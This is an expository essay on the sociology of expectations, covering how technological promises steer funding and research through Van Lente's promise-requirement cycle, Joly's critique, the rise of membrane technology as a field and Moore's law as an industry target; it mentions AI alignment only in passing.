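# The Sociology of Expectations: How Promises About Technology Shape Funding, Regulation and Research, and What This Says About the Promise That AI Will Align AI

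## How promises about technology act on the present

The sociology of expectations is a line of research within science and technology studies, the branch of social science that examines how people produce scientific knowledge and technology. Its researchers study what people say about technologies that do not yet exist, and what others do because of it. In this literature, an expectation is a statement about a future technology that circulates among people who act on it. A promise is an expectation that somebody puts forward to win support, money or permission. Researchers in the field care whether a forecast turns out right, but most of their work examines who changed a budget, a research plan or a regulation because of it before anyone could know.

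New technologies depend on promises because they work badly at first. *Biomass boom or bubble*, a study of expectations about turning biomass into gas for energy, attributes the strong influence of expectations on early research and demonstration to the lack of technical or economic performance to go by. Brown and Michael make the same point in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) about any venture that must keep its investors before it has shown practical use. Forecasts also tend to run high. Brown observed in *Hope Against Hype* (2003) that early hopes are rarely in proportion to later results, though he allowed for exceptions.

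### A field that began with a thesis

*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993), a Dutch doctoral thesis from the University of Twente, is the founding work. Van Lente held that social studies of technology had somewhat neglected expectations, and he examined their effects on three scales. He followed a single research project inside the chemical company AKZO, where expectations shaped the agenda and protected the project. He traced the rise of membrane technology at the level of a whole sector, and he used the worldwide race to build high-definition television to study Western culture at large. His central claim was that promises turn into requirements on all three scales.

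He also thought that expectations were becoming more important because industry and government had taken what he called a "strategic turn". Borup and Konrad (2004) explain the phrase in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*. In the last decades of the twentieth century, many countries wrote explicit research and innovation policies and changed their funding systems to match, because they believed that knowledge drives economic growth. Scientists who had mostly talked to colleagues in their own specialism now had to deal with people from very different backgrounds, and firms and ministries had to decide how to respond to a great many promises.

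According to the Expectations Network's *About the network*, scholars from innovation studies, economics, sociology and science studies formed the group in 2002. They wanted to find out whether cycles of hype and disappointment are a general phenomenon, whether a more constructive approach to expectations is possible, and how anyone might exercise quality control over expectations, according to the programme of an early meeting in Utrecht, *Expectations in Science & Technology* (Expectations Network, 2003). The usual starting point today is a survey by Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente (2006), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Alvial-Palavicino (2015), in *The Future as Practice*, uses its definition of expectations as "real time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". She adds that expectations are collective, and that over time people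 come to treat them as self-evident and stop asking for reasons.

The word "promise" has caused some bad feeling. Nerlich (2017), in *Promises, promises, promises*, examined a Twitter exchange about solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. David Keith had said that the technique would be cheap and technically easy, and Jack Stilgoe, who works in science and technology studies, called this a promise. Keith replied that he was not sure what promise he was supposed to be making, and in his book the passage leads straight on to the dangers. Nerlich concluded that in everyday speech a promise creates an obligation, and breaking it is a moral lapse. Scholars of expectations mostly use the word for a statement that raises a possibility on which other people then act. This distinction matters for blame, because evidence that investors acted on a scientist's statement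 does not show that the scientist made a commitment.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The Expectations Network holds that expectations are "fundamentally decisive" for the fortunes of technologies. That phrase covers three separate claims, and a writer can easily prove one and then proceed as if all three were proved.

The most modest claim is that promises affect where resources go. To support it, a historian needs to show that the promise was circulating before the money came and that the funders cited it. Even then, a striking laboratory result may have prompted both the funding and the promise, in which case the promise had no effect of its own. It helps to compare the case with, for example, a neighbouring line of research that had equally good results but nobody making large claims for it.

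A further claim is that promises change what people build. Scientists can take money under a new heading and carry on as before, so a grant letter doesn't prove that the design changed. The evidence has to come from specifications, test plans, prototypes and the projects that a laboratory dropped. This evidence is often available. Alvial-Palavicino stresses that expectations take effect through material carriers such as prototypes, standards and procedures, which historians can date.

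The boldest claim is that promises are self-fulfilling. The sociologist Robert Merton described the pattern in 1948, and Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* applies his example of a bank to technology. A rumour spreads that the bank will fail. Depositors hurry to withdraw their savings, the bank cannot pay everyone at once, and it fails, although it would have survived if nobody had believed the rumour. For a technology, one likewise has to show both that the promised thing arrived and that without the belief it would have come later, in another form or never. The stock example is Moore's law, the forecast of steady growth in computing power, though even there belief could only have an effect within the limits of physics.

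In the sociology of expectations, a statement is performative if it changes the situation it describes, whether or not it comes true. The term goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that a person who says "I promise" is doing something and not just describing it. A performative statement is self-fulfilling only if it helps to bring about what it says. Alvial-Palavicino makes this distinction more precise with four terms that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie devised for economic theories. General performativity means that people use a theory, and effective performativity means that their use of it has some effect. If that effect is to make the economy more like the theory, MacKenzie calls it Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes. If it makes the economy less like the theory, it is counter-performativity. For example, a confident forecast that a country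 will run short of engineers can be counter-performative if it prompts enough students to study engineering to prevent the shortage.

Two of her cautions apply to every case study in the field. Performativity is visible only in hindsight, and most expectations never materialise, however strongly they shape the work done in their name. Together, these cautions risk making the theory untestable, because if success and failure both show the power of a promise, no outcome could count against the idea that promises are powerful. A case study can avoid this problem by naming a particular decision and giving grounds for thinking that it would have gone otherwise without the promise.

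### The promise-requirement cycle

The central mechanism in Van Lente's thesis is the promise-requirement cycle. Once people accept a promise, it becomes a set of demands, they judge progress by those demands, and the promise changes in response to the results. According to Borup and Konrad, the cycle starts with a vague picture of a possible world. Once others take that picture seriously, they derive more specific functions from it. These functions define a protected space, meaning funding and tolerance that let a technology develop before people expect proof that it works.

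In a hypothetical case, a chemist tells her national research council that a binder made from clay and ash could replace cement and save the fuel that cement kilns burn. She has a few thumb-sized samples. The council likes the idea and gives her two million euros for three years. During that time, nobody will ask her to sell anything or match the price of ordinary cement.

The council's officials need something they can check, so they agree with her on a milestone: by the end of the second year, a test block will reach a strength of 40 megapascals, enough for the frame of an ordinary building. The figure she hoped for in her proposal is now a requirement, so she hires a mechanical engineer instead of the second chemist she had planned on. She also gives up a slow-setting recipe that looked more durable, because it would miss the date. Two rival groups start reporting their results against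 40 megapascals because the council now asks everybody about that figure.

At the end of the second year the blocks reach 27 megapascals. The chemist reports the shortfall and points out that the figure has tripled since the first samples. She proposes starting with paving slabs and garden walls and returning to buildings once she finds a better additive. The council agrees and completes the first cycle by setting a new milestone of 30 megapascals at a price close to that of ordinary slabs.

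From outside, it is hard to tell whether a renewal like this is sound learning or indulgence. It helps to ask whether the original test stayed on the record after the blocks failed it, and whether anyone wrote down that the new test is easier. The council has now vouched for the programme in public, and the chemist has staff and a test rig, so each has more to lose from stopping than it had two years before. Borup and Konrad note that repeated rounds may narrow the gap between promise and performance, but do not always. They contrast the cycle with an ordinary purchase, where the product usually arrives soon after the promise and differs little from it. A builder who buys a bag of cement with a strength printed on it, for example, can take it back the next day.

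Cycles also sit inside larger ones. Alvial-Palavicino describes "umbrella promises", which are broad, open-ended and shared by many people. The narrower promises beneath them help to keep them plausible. In the invented case, the umbrella promise might be low-carbon building. If the slabs crack, the council can close the project and still believe in low-carbon building, because no test of a slab could refute such a general hope. Joly observes that generic promises do not in principle face tests of validity, though they can shift when enough of the particular promises under them fail.

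Van Lente and Arie Rip, his colleague in the network, called expectations "prospective structures to be filled by agency" (quoted in Alvial-Palavicino). A promise implies roles that nobody yet fills, such as a supplier, a test laboratory, a first customer, and a regulator who will have to write a standard. As people take on these roles, they begin to rely on one another, and an expectation that anyone could once have ignored starts to bind them, somewhat as a contract would.

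### What expectations are good for

In 2012 van Lente credited expectations with giving innovation legitimacy, direction and coordination. He did not mean the account above as criticism, though much of it may sound that way.

Legitimacy is the justification for spending on something that does not work yet. It gives an official grounds to approve the binder and tolerate two years of weak blocks, which helps to create the protected space. Expectations also give research direction, which it needs because there are more possible next steps than anyone can take. Because the chemist expects the binder to hold up buildings one day, she works on strength this year and leaves colour alone. Coordination means getting people who depend on each other to start work at the right time. A machine builder will not design a mixer for a binder that nobody plans to make, and the chemist cannot show what her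 binder is worth without a mixer. If both expect the material to come, both can start, even if the forecast is inaccurate.

On this view, forbidding overstatement would make claims more honest but would also prevent some research from starting. Joly, a critic of the promise economy, accepts that new options need time to develop without pressure for quick returns, and that they have to compete for public money. Somebody therefore has to make a credible claim of improvement before any exploration can begin. A chemist who told the council only what her thumb-sized samples had shown would probably lose the funding to one who talked about what the work could do for cities.

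The legitimacy, direction and coordination that promises provide also have drawbacks. Legitimacy that protects a young project can keep protecting it when it deserves to end. Direction pulls people off other paths, as when the chemist dropped the durable recipe. Coordination leaves many parties exposed to a single forecast, some more than others. Alvial-Palavicino reports that core developers tend to stay committed through periods of disappointment, while others enter and leave as the mood changes. Whether a promise does more good than harm depends largely on what would have happened without it. A good deal of inflation is tolerable if the technology would otherwise go unexplored, but an inflated promise does harm, even when some of it comes true, if it takes money from a rival with better prospects and a quieter advocate. The general theory cannot settle which of these holds, so the answer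 has to come from individual cases.

### What a promise needs, and how it closes off alternatives

Joly gives the fullest critical account. He studies what he calls a regime, a settled set of rules and habits under which promises determine where money and talent go. He starts with what a promise needs to succeed.

A promise about technology needs a problem to solve, and it is more attractive when the problem is urgent and widely acknowledged. The person making the promise says in effect, "You have a problem and I have the solution", and in doing so also defines the problem. If the trouble with cement is that kilns burn fuel, a binder that needs no kiln is the answer. But if people pour too much concrete, the binder is only one option, alongside building with timber and repairing old buildings. Promoters therefore have reason to present the alternatives as exhausted.

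A promise also needs legitimacy, by which Joly means reasons for people to freely accept a limit on what they can do now or later. (For van Lente, expectations supply legitimacy. The two accounts are compatible if a promise draws on a value people already hold and passes some of that value's authority on to the project.) Joly finds two main devices for providing legitimacy. One is the appeal to progress, an example of what the linguist McGee called an ideograph, which is an abstract word, like "freedom" or "equality", that commits people to a goal without defining it precisely. Where faith in progress has weakened, sustainable development often takes its place. The other device is urgency, as in the claim that Europe must join the race or fall behind because latecomers will find no place. A moral version of this appeal is the claim that delaying a technology that could relieve suffering is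 itself wrong.

A promise also needs credibility, which depends on the past record of whoever makes it and on who supports it. Joly argues that specialists in the subject have to support a promise, or it cannot withstand opposition. It must then convince government laboratories, agencies, companies and venture capitalists, and survive public opinion. Describing technical advance as a law can strengthen a promise by making the future seem inevitable and resistance pointless. Joly suggests, more as an assumption than a finding, that broad promises depend mainly on legitimacy and specific ones on credibility. That would explain why a field can keep its standing while its projects disappoint.

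What follows is a narrowing. At the start there are several options, then a promise singles out one of them, the promise hardens into requirements, and in the end the chosen path looks like a necessity. Joly's explanation of the last step comes from economics, where W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how increasing returns can fix a technology in place. Returns increase when each new user makes the technology more attractive to the next. There are four sources of this, and the invented binder could benefit from all of them:

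- Complementary technologies: firms design mixers, moulds and additives to suit it, and these do not suit its rivals.
- Economies of scale: a large plant makes each tonne more cheaply than a small one.
- Learning by use: builders find out how long it takes to dry in winter and stop making expensive mistakes.
- Network effects: once many engineers know the material and building codes cover it, choosing it is easier for everyone else.

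Promises can make a technology cheaper than a rival that had more room to improve. Suppose that two binders each cost 100 euros a tonne, and that the cost of the chemist's falls by 10 per cent every time total output doubles. Grants and early orders carry it through three doublings, and its price drops to about 73 euros. The other binder's cost would have fallen by 15 per cent per doubling, reaching about 61 euros after the same three doublings. But nobody promised much for it or made it in quantity, so it still costs 100. A builder who compares prices now will sensibly choose the worse technology, even if nobody has deceived him, and his order will widen the gap. Economists and historians call this lock-in, when earlier commitments make it costly to leave one technical path for another. Joly quotes the sociologist Bruno Latour as saying that technologies become efficient because people use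 them.

In real life, nobody knows the figure of 61 euros. Joly acknowledges that this weakens most arguments about lock-in, since we cannot be sure that the path taken was the most efficient, and we cannot refute someone who claims that another would have been better. A technology may have lasted because it was good, so a convincing case for lock-in has to show that a rival was also promising at the time of the choice and lost support for reasons other than its results. Funders face a risk whenever they choose. If they never commit, the new option never develops, and if they commit early, they may commit to the wrong one. The narrowing of options is also not always completed, because materials and people sometimes don't behave as the promoter planned.

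Joly's more serious criticisms are about accountability. Promoters tell investors and patent offices that a technology is radically new, but tell a worried public that it is nothing out of the ordinary, and people who hear both versions stop trusting either. A government agency that advocates for a promise acquires a stake in the outcome, even though it is supposed to protect the public interest. And when everyone regards disappointment as a natural phase, as in the hype curve popularised by the consultancy Gartner, nobody is held responsible for causing it.

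He sees "collective experimentation" as an alternative, in which the people concerned with a problem try things out together without a grand promise to guide them. His main example is open-source software. He admits that the method is slow, loosely coordinated and open to free riders, which are roughly the difficulties that van Lente's three services relieve. Alvial-Palavicino treats the two arrangements as ideal types and thinks expectations will probably play a part in both.

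### Related terms, and the questions to ask

Several terms overlap with "promise" in ordinary use. Hype is a collective rise in attention and expectation beyond what results so far support. A bubble is a rise in asset prices far above their underlying value, usually ending in a sharp fall. A field can attract a lot of hype without a bubble if there is nothing for speculators to buy. A vision is a broad picture of how technology will solve a problem for society, such as the "hydrogen economy" with its clean and sustainable energy. A sociotechnical imaginary, a term from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, is an idea of the good society that people build into their technologies and the institutions around them.

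The same four questions apply to a promise about a water filter, a power station or AI systems that will do the research needed to keep their successors true to human intentions. The first is who made the promise, to whom, and in what sense it was a promise. A scientist who mentions a possibility over dinner makes a weaker commitment than a company that puts a date in a prospectus. The second is what moved as a result. Money is the easiest to trace, but people, rules and research agendas move too, usually away from something else. The third is how the promise was tested, including who set the test, whether they set it before the results were in, and whether anyone had the power to stop the work when it failed. The fourth is who lost out when the promise failed. Investors who lose their stake tend to complain loudly, but taxpayers seldom notice their losses, and there may be no record of the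 researcher whose rival idea never got its first grant.

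## How "membrane technology" became a funded field

Before the late 1970s, few people thought of membranes as a single field of technology. By the end of the 1980s, the Netherlands had a national research programme for them. Van Lente used this change as the sector-level case in his thesis, and in 1998 he and Arie Rip published an article on it, *The Rise of Membrane Technology*. They argue that people began to use one name for several kinds of work, which let them make promises about all of it at once, and that funding and meetings followed. Inventions play little part in their explanation.

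### Several trades with little in common

A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through more easily than others, and engineers use this property in very different ways. In reverse osmosis, a pump pushes salty water against a dense film that lets the water through and holds back most of the salt. Dialysis doesn't need this pressure. In an artificial kidney, waste products diffuse from the blood through a membrane into a rinsing fluid. Filtration membranes are sieves with extremely small holes that catch bacteria or large molecules. Electrodialysis uses an electric current to pull salt ions through charged membranes.

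Each process had its own customers and history, and a hospital buying kidney machines had no reason to follow news about desalination. Baker (2004), in *Membrane Technology and Applications*, traces the first important use of filtration membranes to the end of the Second World War, when water supplies in Germany and elsewhere in Europe had broken down and drinking water needed safety testing. The US Army paid for the research, which the Millipore Corporation later commercialized. Willem Kolff, a Dutch doctor, demonstrated an artificial kidney in 1945, and others took almost twenty years to make it fit for large-scale use.

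Baker, an engineer at a Californian membrane company, began working on membranes as a graduate student in 1963. He remembers the subject as a small area of materials science and writes that "what is now called membrane technology did not exist". Membranes had no large industrial uses, and by his estimate industry bought at most $20 million worth a year around 1960, in 2003 dollars. By the time he wrote, sales of membranes and equipment had grown more than a hundredfold, but the work was still divided. He counts six industrial branches and three medical ones, and says that few companies work in more than one. "Membrane technology" is therefore an umbrella term, a label that groups separate lines of work into one field that people can promote and fund.

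### How the name changed

Van Lente and Rip looked for the change in the titles of articles in four trade magazines. From 1978 to 1983, 31 titles contained the word "filtration" and 9 contained "technology". From 1984 to 1989, 14 contained "filtration" and 26 contained "technology". The counts total 40 in each period, although a title with both words would count twice. On this measure, the magazines were not printing more about membranes, but writers and editors had changed what they called the subject.

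A shift of 17 titles in six years is small, about three a year across four magazines, and a couple of editors with new habits could account for it. Van Lente and Rip also used a series from the indexes of *Chemical Abstracts*, the reference service that summarises the world's chemical literature. An editor picks a title to attract readers, but an index has to direct chemists to the right paper, so an entry there suggests that a term has become useful to people who aren't promoting anything. However, the chemical literature was growing too, so a rising count of entries means little until one divides it by the total.

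Neither series shows why the words changed. Perhaps people in many industries came to prefer "technology" in those years because it sounded more modern. Counting titles about distillation or drying in the same magazines would help test this.

### Smolders, Lonsdale and the mission to Japan

Words like this need people to spread them, whom Van Lente and Rip call promise champions. Their main Dutch example is Kees Smolders, a professor at what is now the University of Twente. According to the university's *In Memoriam Kees Smolders*, he took up his chair in 1969 as a specialist in colloids and surfaces and was one of the first in the country to concentrate on membranes. The obituary calls him "unique in his persuasiveness" and says that he made scientists and businesses enthusiastic about a very new field. His colleagues put his gift for persuasion ahead of his research, which is interesting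 even though his own university was bound to remember him kindly.

Smolders was also a serious scientist, known for his work on phase inversion, a way of making membranes from a dissolved polymer. The solution is spread in a thin layer, and the polymer is then forced out of solution, for example by dipping the layer in water, so that it sets as a film full of pores. Changing the recipe changes the pores, so one method can produce membranes for many purposes. This gave Smolders a technical reason to see membranes as a single subject, while a maker of water filters saw only filters. His laboratory work also made it much easier for him to convince a chemical company.

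Van Lente and Rip follow him to a Dutch mission that left for Japan in March 1982 to study "membrane filtration technology" and came back to report on "membrane technology". A mission about filtration concerns people who make or buy filters. Without the word "filtration", the report could also interest companies that separate gases, hospitals that clean blood and anyone who wanted to remove salt from water, and a ministry could regard all of them as interested parties.

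In the United States, H. K. Lonsdale of Bend Research in Oregon, the other champion in the study, completed a report sponsored by the Department of Energy and NASA on 2 March 1982, the same month the Dutch left for Japan. Its title, *Membrane Separation Technology in the 1980s*, used almost the same umbrella term as the Dutch did (Lonsdale, 1982). Smolders and his mission therefore look more like local agents of a change under way in several countries than inventors of the field. They could bring that change to The Hague earlier, or with more force, than it would otherwise have arrived.

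Other researchers have since developed the idea of the champion. One paper, in a conference session convened by Audétat, Joly and van Lente (2016), used cases from nanotechnology and additive manufacturing to propose four types of champion, each important at a different stage of a field's growth. According to its abstract, champions find resources, recruit other people and build a preferred vision into everyday practice. They also choose which visions to leave out, which is easy to overlook in a success story. Sources describe how persuasive Smolders was, but nobody seems to have recorded which Dutch chemists had other plans for the same money.

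### What the name made it possible to say

Van Lente and Rip say the new name opened a rhetorical space, meaning that a shared label gives people something to make claims about before there is much of a field. Nobody could say that the Netherlands was falling behind in membrane technology until the term was in use. People could then also ask who was ahead, how big the market was and what the government meant to do, and anyone who tried to answer was treating the field as real. Nanotechnology later became a much larger example of an umbrella term.

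*Membrane Separation Systems* (Baker, Cussler and colleagues, 1990) made such claims after the field's name was established. In this American report, six experts assessed research needs for the Department of Energy. They put worldwide sales of industrial membrane systems at more than a billion dollars a year and warned that Japanese and, to a lesser extent, European competitors were challenging the American lead. Both statements depend on treating membrane technology as a single field. The billion dollars combines sales of desalination equipment, sterile filters and gas separators, although most of their makers did not compete with one another. The figure for any one branch would have been smaller, and probably less impressive to an official dividing a budget.

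The Dutch government followed the mission with a national programme of membrane research. Such a programme has a budget and a committee, and it needs a description of what it covers. Somebody must then decide whether a given proposal is about membranes, so a chemist who wants a grant has reason to describe her work as membrane research. The general promise also turned into specific research demands, through the promise-requirement cycle. Researchers who had never thought of themselves as colleagues began to meet at the programme's events.

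### Why the firms came

Van Lente and Rip give figures for one of those events, a programme day in 1989. The 72 people from universities brought 26 posters about their research, while the 82 people from firms brought 6.

According to van Lente and Rip, most of the firms had no pressing problem that membranes would solve and attended mainly because they did not want to miss something their competitors might use. The poster count doesn't prove this by itself. Academics gain from showing their results, but a company with a good membrane has good reason not to display it until the patent is secure, so a deeply committed firm and a merely curious one could both have come without a poster. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the firms were spending on membranes and what reasons they gave the researchers.

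Caution is still a plausible motive, because attending costs so little. Suppose a dairy company loses 500 guilders' worth of work when an engineer spends a day at the meeting, and missing a useful new process would cost it a million. Sending him is then worthwhile if there is at least a one in 2,000 chance that attending will prevent that loss. The dairy can think the promises about membranes are greatly exaggerated and still send somebody every year. Others in the hall cannot see this reasoning. A rival notices that the dairy has come and decides it should come too, and an official who counts 82 people from industry may take them as evidence of demand.

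This is an example of what van Lente and Rip call mutual positioning. Once enough people refer to a field, each organisation has to work out where it stands in relation to the field and to the other organisations, whether as a leader, possible customer, supplier or watchful sceptic. Ignoring the field also becomes a position, which a manager may have to defend to the board. People adjust to what they think others will do, so a field can gain members even if none of them is sure of its prospects. Attendance, membership and small research contracts are therefore weak evidence of belief in the field, because organisations may take part only to avoid being the one that stayed away.

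Some firms had more at stake, including X-Flow, a membrane company in the study that Smolders helped to start in the 1980s, according to the University of Twente. Its research manager, Erik Roesink, later became a part-time professor of membrane technology at Twente. He told the interviewer Olav Lammers that membranes were now the dominant technique in water treatment and that the Netherlands had had a strong "membrane culture" for years. Roesink had by then spent some forty years in the business, so he is hardly a neutral judge of its importance. But his career shows how a young field that needed both suppliers and professors drew them from the same small group of people.

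### From a field to a list of things to do

Mutual positioning gets people involved, and agenda building gives them something to work on. In van Lente and Rip's account, once a promising option is on somebody's agenda, people have to give reasons for not pursuing it. Items on different agendas also begin to refer to one another. A company cites the national programme to justify its own project, and the people running the programme cite the company as proof that industry is interested.

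The American assessment of 1990 is an unusually explicit example of agenda building. The Department of Energy was spending about 4.5 million dollars a year on membrane research across five programmes. Baker and colleagues divided the field into seven areas, one per chapter. They called four areas mature (reverse osmosis, electrodialysis and two kinds of filtration), two developing and one emerging. The group listed five to seven research topics for each area, then merged them into a single list of 38, ranked by priority. In the preface, the department called the result a "blueprint" for the next 5 to 20 years.

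The experts gave first place to membranes that could separate one organic liquid from another by pervaporation, a job usually done by distillation. In pervaporation, one side of a membrane touches a liquid mixture and part of the mixture comes off the other side as vapour. The choice fits the promise that opens the report, an earlier government study's estimate that membranes could save over one quad of energy a year, the equivalent of 170 million barrels of oil, in separations that turn liquid into vapour. American industry used about 29.5 quads in 1987, so the promised saving was more than 3 per cent of the total. A process that was hardly in use could therefore rank above improvements to membranes that factories already used. In 2004 Baker reported more than a hundred pervaporation plants for drying alcohol, but he described other uses of the process as still at an early commercial stage.

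The experts ranked pervaporation against microfiltration, and ten more experts reviewed the outcome. They were not asked whether the department would save more energy by improving distillation columns. Several of them worked for membrane companies or research groups, which was not underhand, since membrane experts are the people to ask about membranes. But because membrane technology was already an established field by 1990, the question was limited to membranes. The resulting list therefore compares only membrane technologies, although it can look like a broader comparison of options.

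### The case for a technical explanation

Engineers tell this history differently. Baker credits a discovery with turning membranes from a laboratory tool into an industry. In the early 1960s, Sidney Loeb and Srinivasa Sourirajan learned to make a membrane with an extremely thin selective skin on a thick, porous support. The thin skin let more water through, and the support kept it from tearing. The new membrane passed ten times as much water as any other then available, which made desalination by reverse osmosis a practical possibility. Better materials followed, as did ways of packing a large area of membrane into a small space. By 1980, Baker writes, four membrane processes were in use in large plants around the world. On this account, the field got its name because the technology by then existed, and Smolders persuaded people because he was right about it.

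This explains the growth in sales very well, but it explains less well why different membranes were grouped under one label. The discovery came some twenty years before the mission to Japan, and reverse osmosis had prospered without sharing a label with the artificial kidney. Baker treats medical membranes as an independent development. The technical story also involved promises. Baker gives part of the credit to large sums from the US government's Office of Saline Water, and Lammers reports that the pioneers were inspired by President Kennedy's remark that whoever could turn salt water into fresh would deserve two Nobel prizes, one for the technology and one for peace. But that promise concerned a single product, and people could pursue it without believing in a field of membrane technology.

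A better objection is that the word "filtration" may have become too narrow. In 1980 the chemical company Monsanto introduced a membrane that separates hydrogen from other gases, and the first commercial pervaporation systems followed later in the decade. Few engineers would call either process filtration. If the magazines began to write about gases, they needed a wider word, and their new titles may reflect a change in the products. One could test this by sorting the 26 "technology" titles of 1984 to 1989 by subject. If most were about the same water filters as before, van Lente and Rip's explanation would be considerably stronger. If most were about gases, the change in wording probably followed a change in the engineering. For now, the technical history seems to explain better why anyone found the promise believable, and the common name seems to explain better why a ministry could fund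 so many different things in one programme.

### What a single case can establish

A close study like this one is good at showing the order of events and how they happened. Dated documents show that the mission changed its vocabulary before the Dutch programme began, and they let readers trace a word from a travel report to a policy and see who carried it. This is enough to reject the idea that the programme merely recognised a field that already existed in the Netherlands, with its own meetings and identity. It also makes the claim that promises move resources more credible than a correlation alone would, because the study shows the steps between promise and funding.

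The membrane case cannot show how much difference the label made. The Dutch government might have funded desalination and gas separation under two other headings, at the same cost and with the same results. To find out, one would need to compare the Netherlands with a country that had similar universities and firms but no membrane programme, or compare membranes with a related group of separation methods that had similar results but never got a common name. Van Lente and Rip also chose a field that they knew had succeeded. Researchers have promoted other umbrella terms that ministries did not take up, and without studying those, nobody can say how often a good label works.

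The case comes closest to a self-fulfilling promise in its institutions. People who spoke of membrane technology as a field helped to make it one, and in the Netherlands the field outlived the programme. According to the University of Twente, the leadership of its group passed from Smolders to Heiner Strathmann, who had written the American assessment with five others, and then to Matthias Wessling. In 2023 the university celebrated fifty years of membrane research and opened a new laboratory for water and membranes. That dates the beginning to the early 1970s, several years before the umbrella term caught on. Baker's history of the field starts even earlier, in 1748, with a French abbé who watched water seep through a diaphragm. Once a label succeeds, people apply it to earlier work, which makes it harder to remember that the field could have had other boundaries.

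It is unclear whether the membrane story is typical of its time. Several scholars hold that promises came to dominate research policy from the 1970s onwards, but a paper in a session that Audétat and colleagues organised in 2016 acknowledged that this claim "does not draw on empirical evidence". It proposed to start filling the gap by examining whether people had made and received promises in much the same way about two technologies from before the 1970s, nuclear energy and the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution.

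## Moore's law as a target the industry set itself

Moore's law is the expectation that the number of transistors on a computer chip will double about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many of them. Gordon Moore made the original forecast in 1965, when he ran research at the American company Fairchild Semiconductor, and he co-founded Intel three years later. Engineers have to design each new generation of chips and somebody has to pay them, so the "law" isn't a law of nature.

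Moore's forecast had a number and a date, whereas the promoters of membrane technology helped to create a field without committing it to a rate of progress. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) reports that academics and journalists regard the forecast as the premier example of a self-fulfilling prophecy in technology. It is the strongest candidate, though there is less evidence for it than its reputation suggests.

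### The forecast and its revision

Moore's first argument, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about cost. Adding components to a simple chip makes each one cheaper, because the silicon and package cost about the same either way. But a more crowded chip is more likely to contain a flaw, so past a certain point manufacturers throw away so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason why it should not continue to do so for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

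Moore had drawn his line through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*. But he also checked that 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch at the spacing manufacturers could already achieve. To reduce the number of faulty chips, he wrote, "Only the engineering effort is needed." The forecast depended from the start on people making that effort.

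Moore, by then at Intel, worked out in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) where the growth in components per chip had come from. Doubling every year from 1959 to 1975 gives an increase of about 65,000 times. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had made them about 32 times denser, which together account for a factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, which used less of the surface for insulation and wiring.

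Moore thought that cleverer design could contribute at most another factor of four, because the newest memory chips wasted so little space. The other two sources alone would have produced a doubling about every 21 months. He suggested that growth might slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

Moore was right about the new rate but wrong about when the slowdown would start. The memory chips he had in mind were charge-coupled devices, which store data as small packets of electric charge. Mollick reports that they failed as memories because natural background radiation disturbed them. The slowdown came almost immediately, so the chips of the late 1970s had fewer components than Moore had predicted.

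### Forty years of doubling

The forecast of one doubling every two years implies twenty doublings over forty years, or growth by a factor of about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

Moore's last data point in 1975 was a memory chip that held 16,384 bits, which his trend line puts at about 65,000 components. The Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* gives a figure of 30 billion transistors for 2017 and says such chips still comply with the 1975 forecast. Doubling every two years over the 42 years between the two chips would mean 21 doublings, or growth of about 2.1 million times. That would have taken 65,000 components to about 136 billion, more than four times the actual number. The actual growth was about 460,000 times, or a doubling about every 27 months.

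However, the 65,000 figure is read off a trend line. Counting one component per bit instead gives a starting figure of 16,384, growth of about 1.8 million times, and a doubling time of almost exactly two years. Over such a long period, a fourfold difference in the starting count changes the doubling time by less than three months. The record therefore supports doubling "about every two years" but cannot show that the industry kept precisely to schedule.

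Whether Moore's law looks accurate depends heavily on which version one tests. Moore first predicted a doubling every year, then every two years, and journalists often say every eighteen months. Over forty years, doubling every eighteen months multiplies the starting number by about 100 million, while doubling every year multiplies it by about a trillion. Mollick argues that the law looks so accurate because people revised it as the industry changed, and he describes it as several laws that replaced one another. People also changed which chips they counted. By the early 1980s, engineers applied the law to memory chips, which are easy to design and very dense, and left out microprocessors, which would have fallen below the curve.

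This is another promise-requirement cycle, in which the promise itself changes in response to results. The 1975 revision was better than most because Moore published his reasons and committed to a new rate before the results were known. But whether the industry kept Moore's promise for half a century depends on which version of the promise one means.

### From forecast to timetable

Intel could not keep up the pace alone, because printing finer lines on silicon requires better exposure machines and purer materials, and chip companies buy most of these from other firms. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, this dependence led Moore and his closest associates to promote the law heavily throughout the industry. They then created national, and later international, technology roadmaps to set the direction and pace of innovation.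 The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, published national editions in 1994 and 1997.

A roadmap of this kind is a shared timetable. It lists the features chips should have in a given year and the equipment and materials manufacturers will need to make them. A toolmaker that takes four years to develop a machine can then start work four years before that date.

A simplified example shows why a common date can matter so much. Suppose a new generation of chips needs products from five suppliers. Each has to spend $30 million, and each will earn $100 million if all five are ready on time and nothing if any is late. Investing makes sense for a supplier if it sees more than a 30 per cent chance that the other four will be ready. If it gives each a 90 per cent chance, and the chances are independent, the combined chance is 66 per cent, so it invests. If it gives each only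 a 70 per cent chance, the combined chance falls to 24 per cent, so it does not invest. If all five suppliers reason this way, the chips arrive in the first case but not in the second, even though the physics is the same.

A believable timetable can move an industry from the second case to the first. The forecast becomes a requirement, because a supplier that misses the date wastes its customers' money as well as its own. The timetable may also hold some firms back, because a supplier that could be ready two years early has little reason to hurry if nobody can use its machine until the other suppliers catch up.

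In a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore said the law had become self-fulfilling in one respect, because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive. He also called the law the best thing he ever did to the Japanese semiconductor industry. Memory chip capacity was quadrupling with each generation, from 1 megabit to 4, 16 and 64. Once Japanese companies understood the pattern, they could plan for the next step as well as anyone, so the public promise helped Intel's rivals as well as its suppliers.

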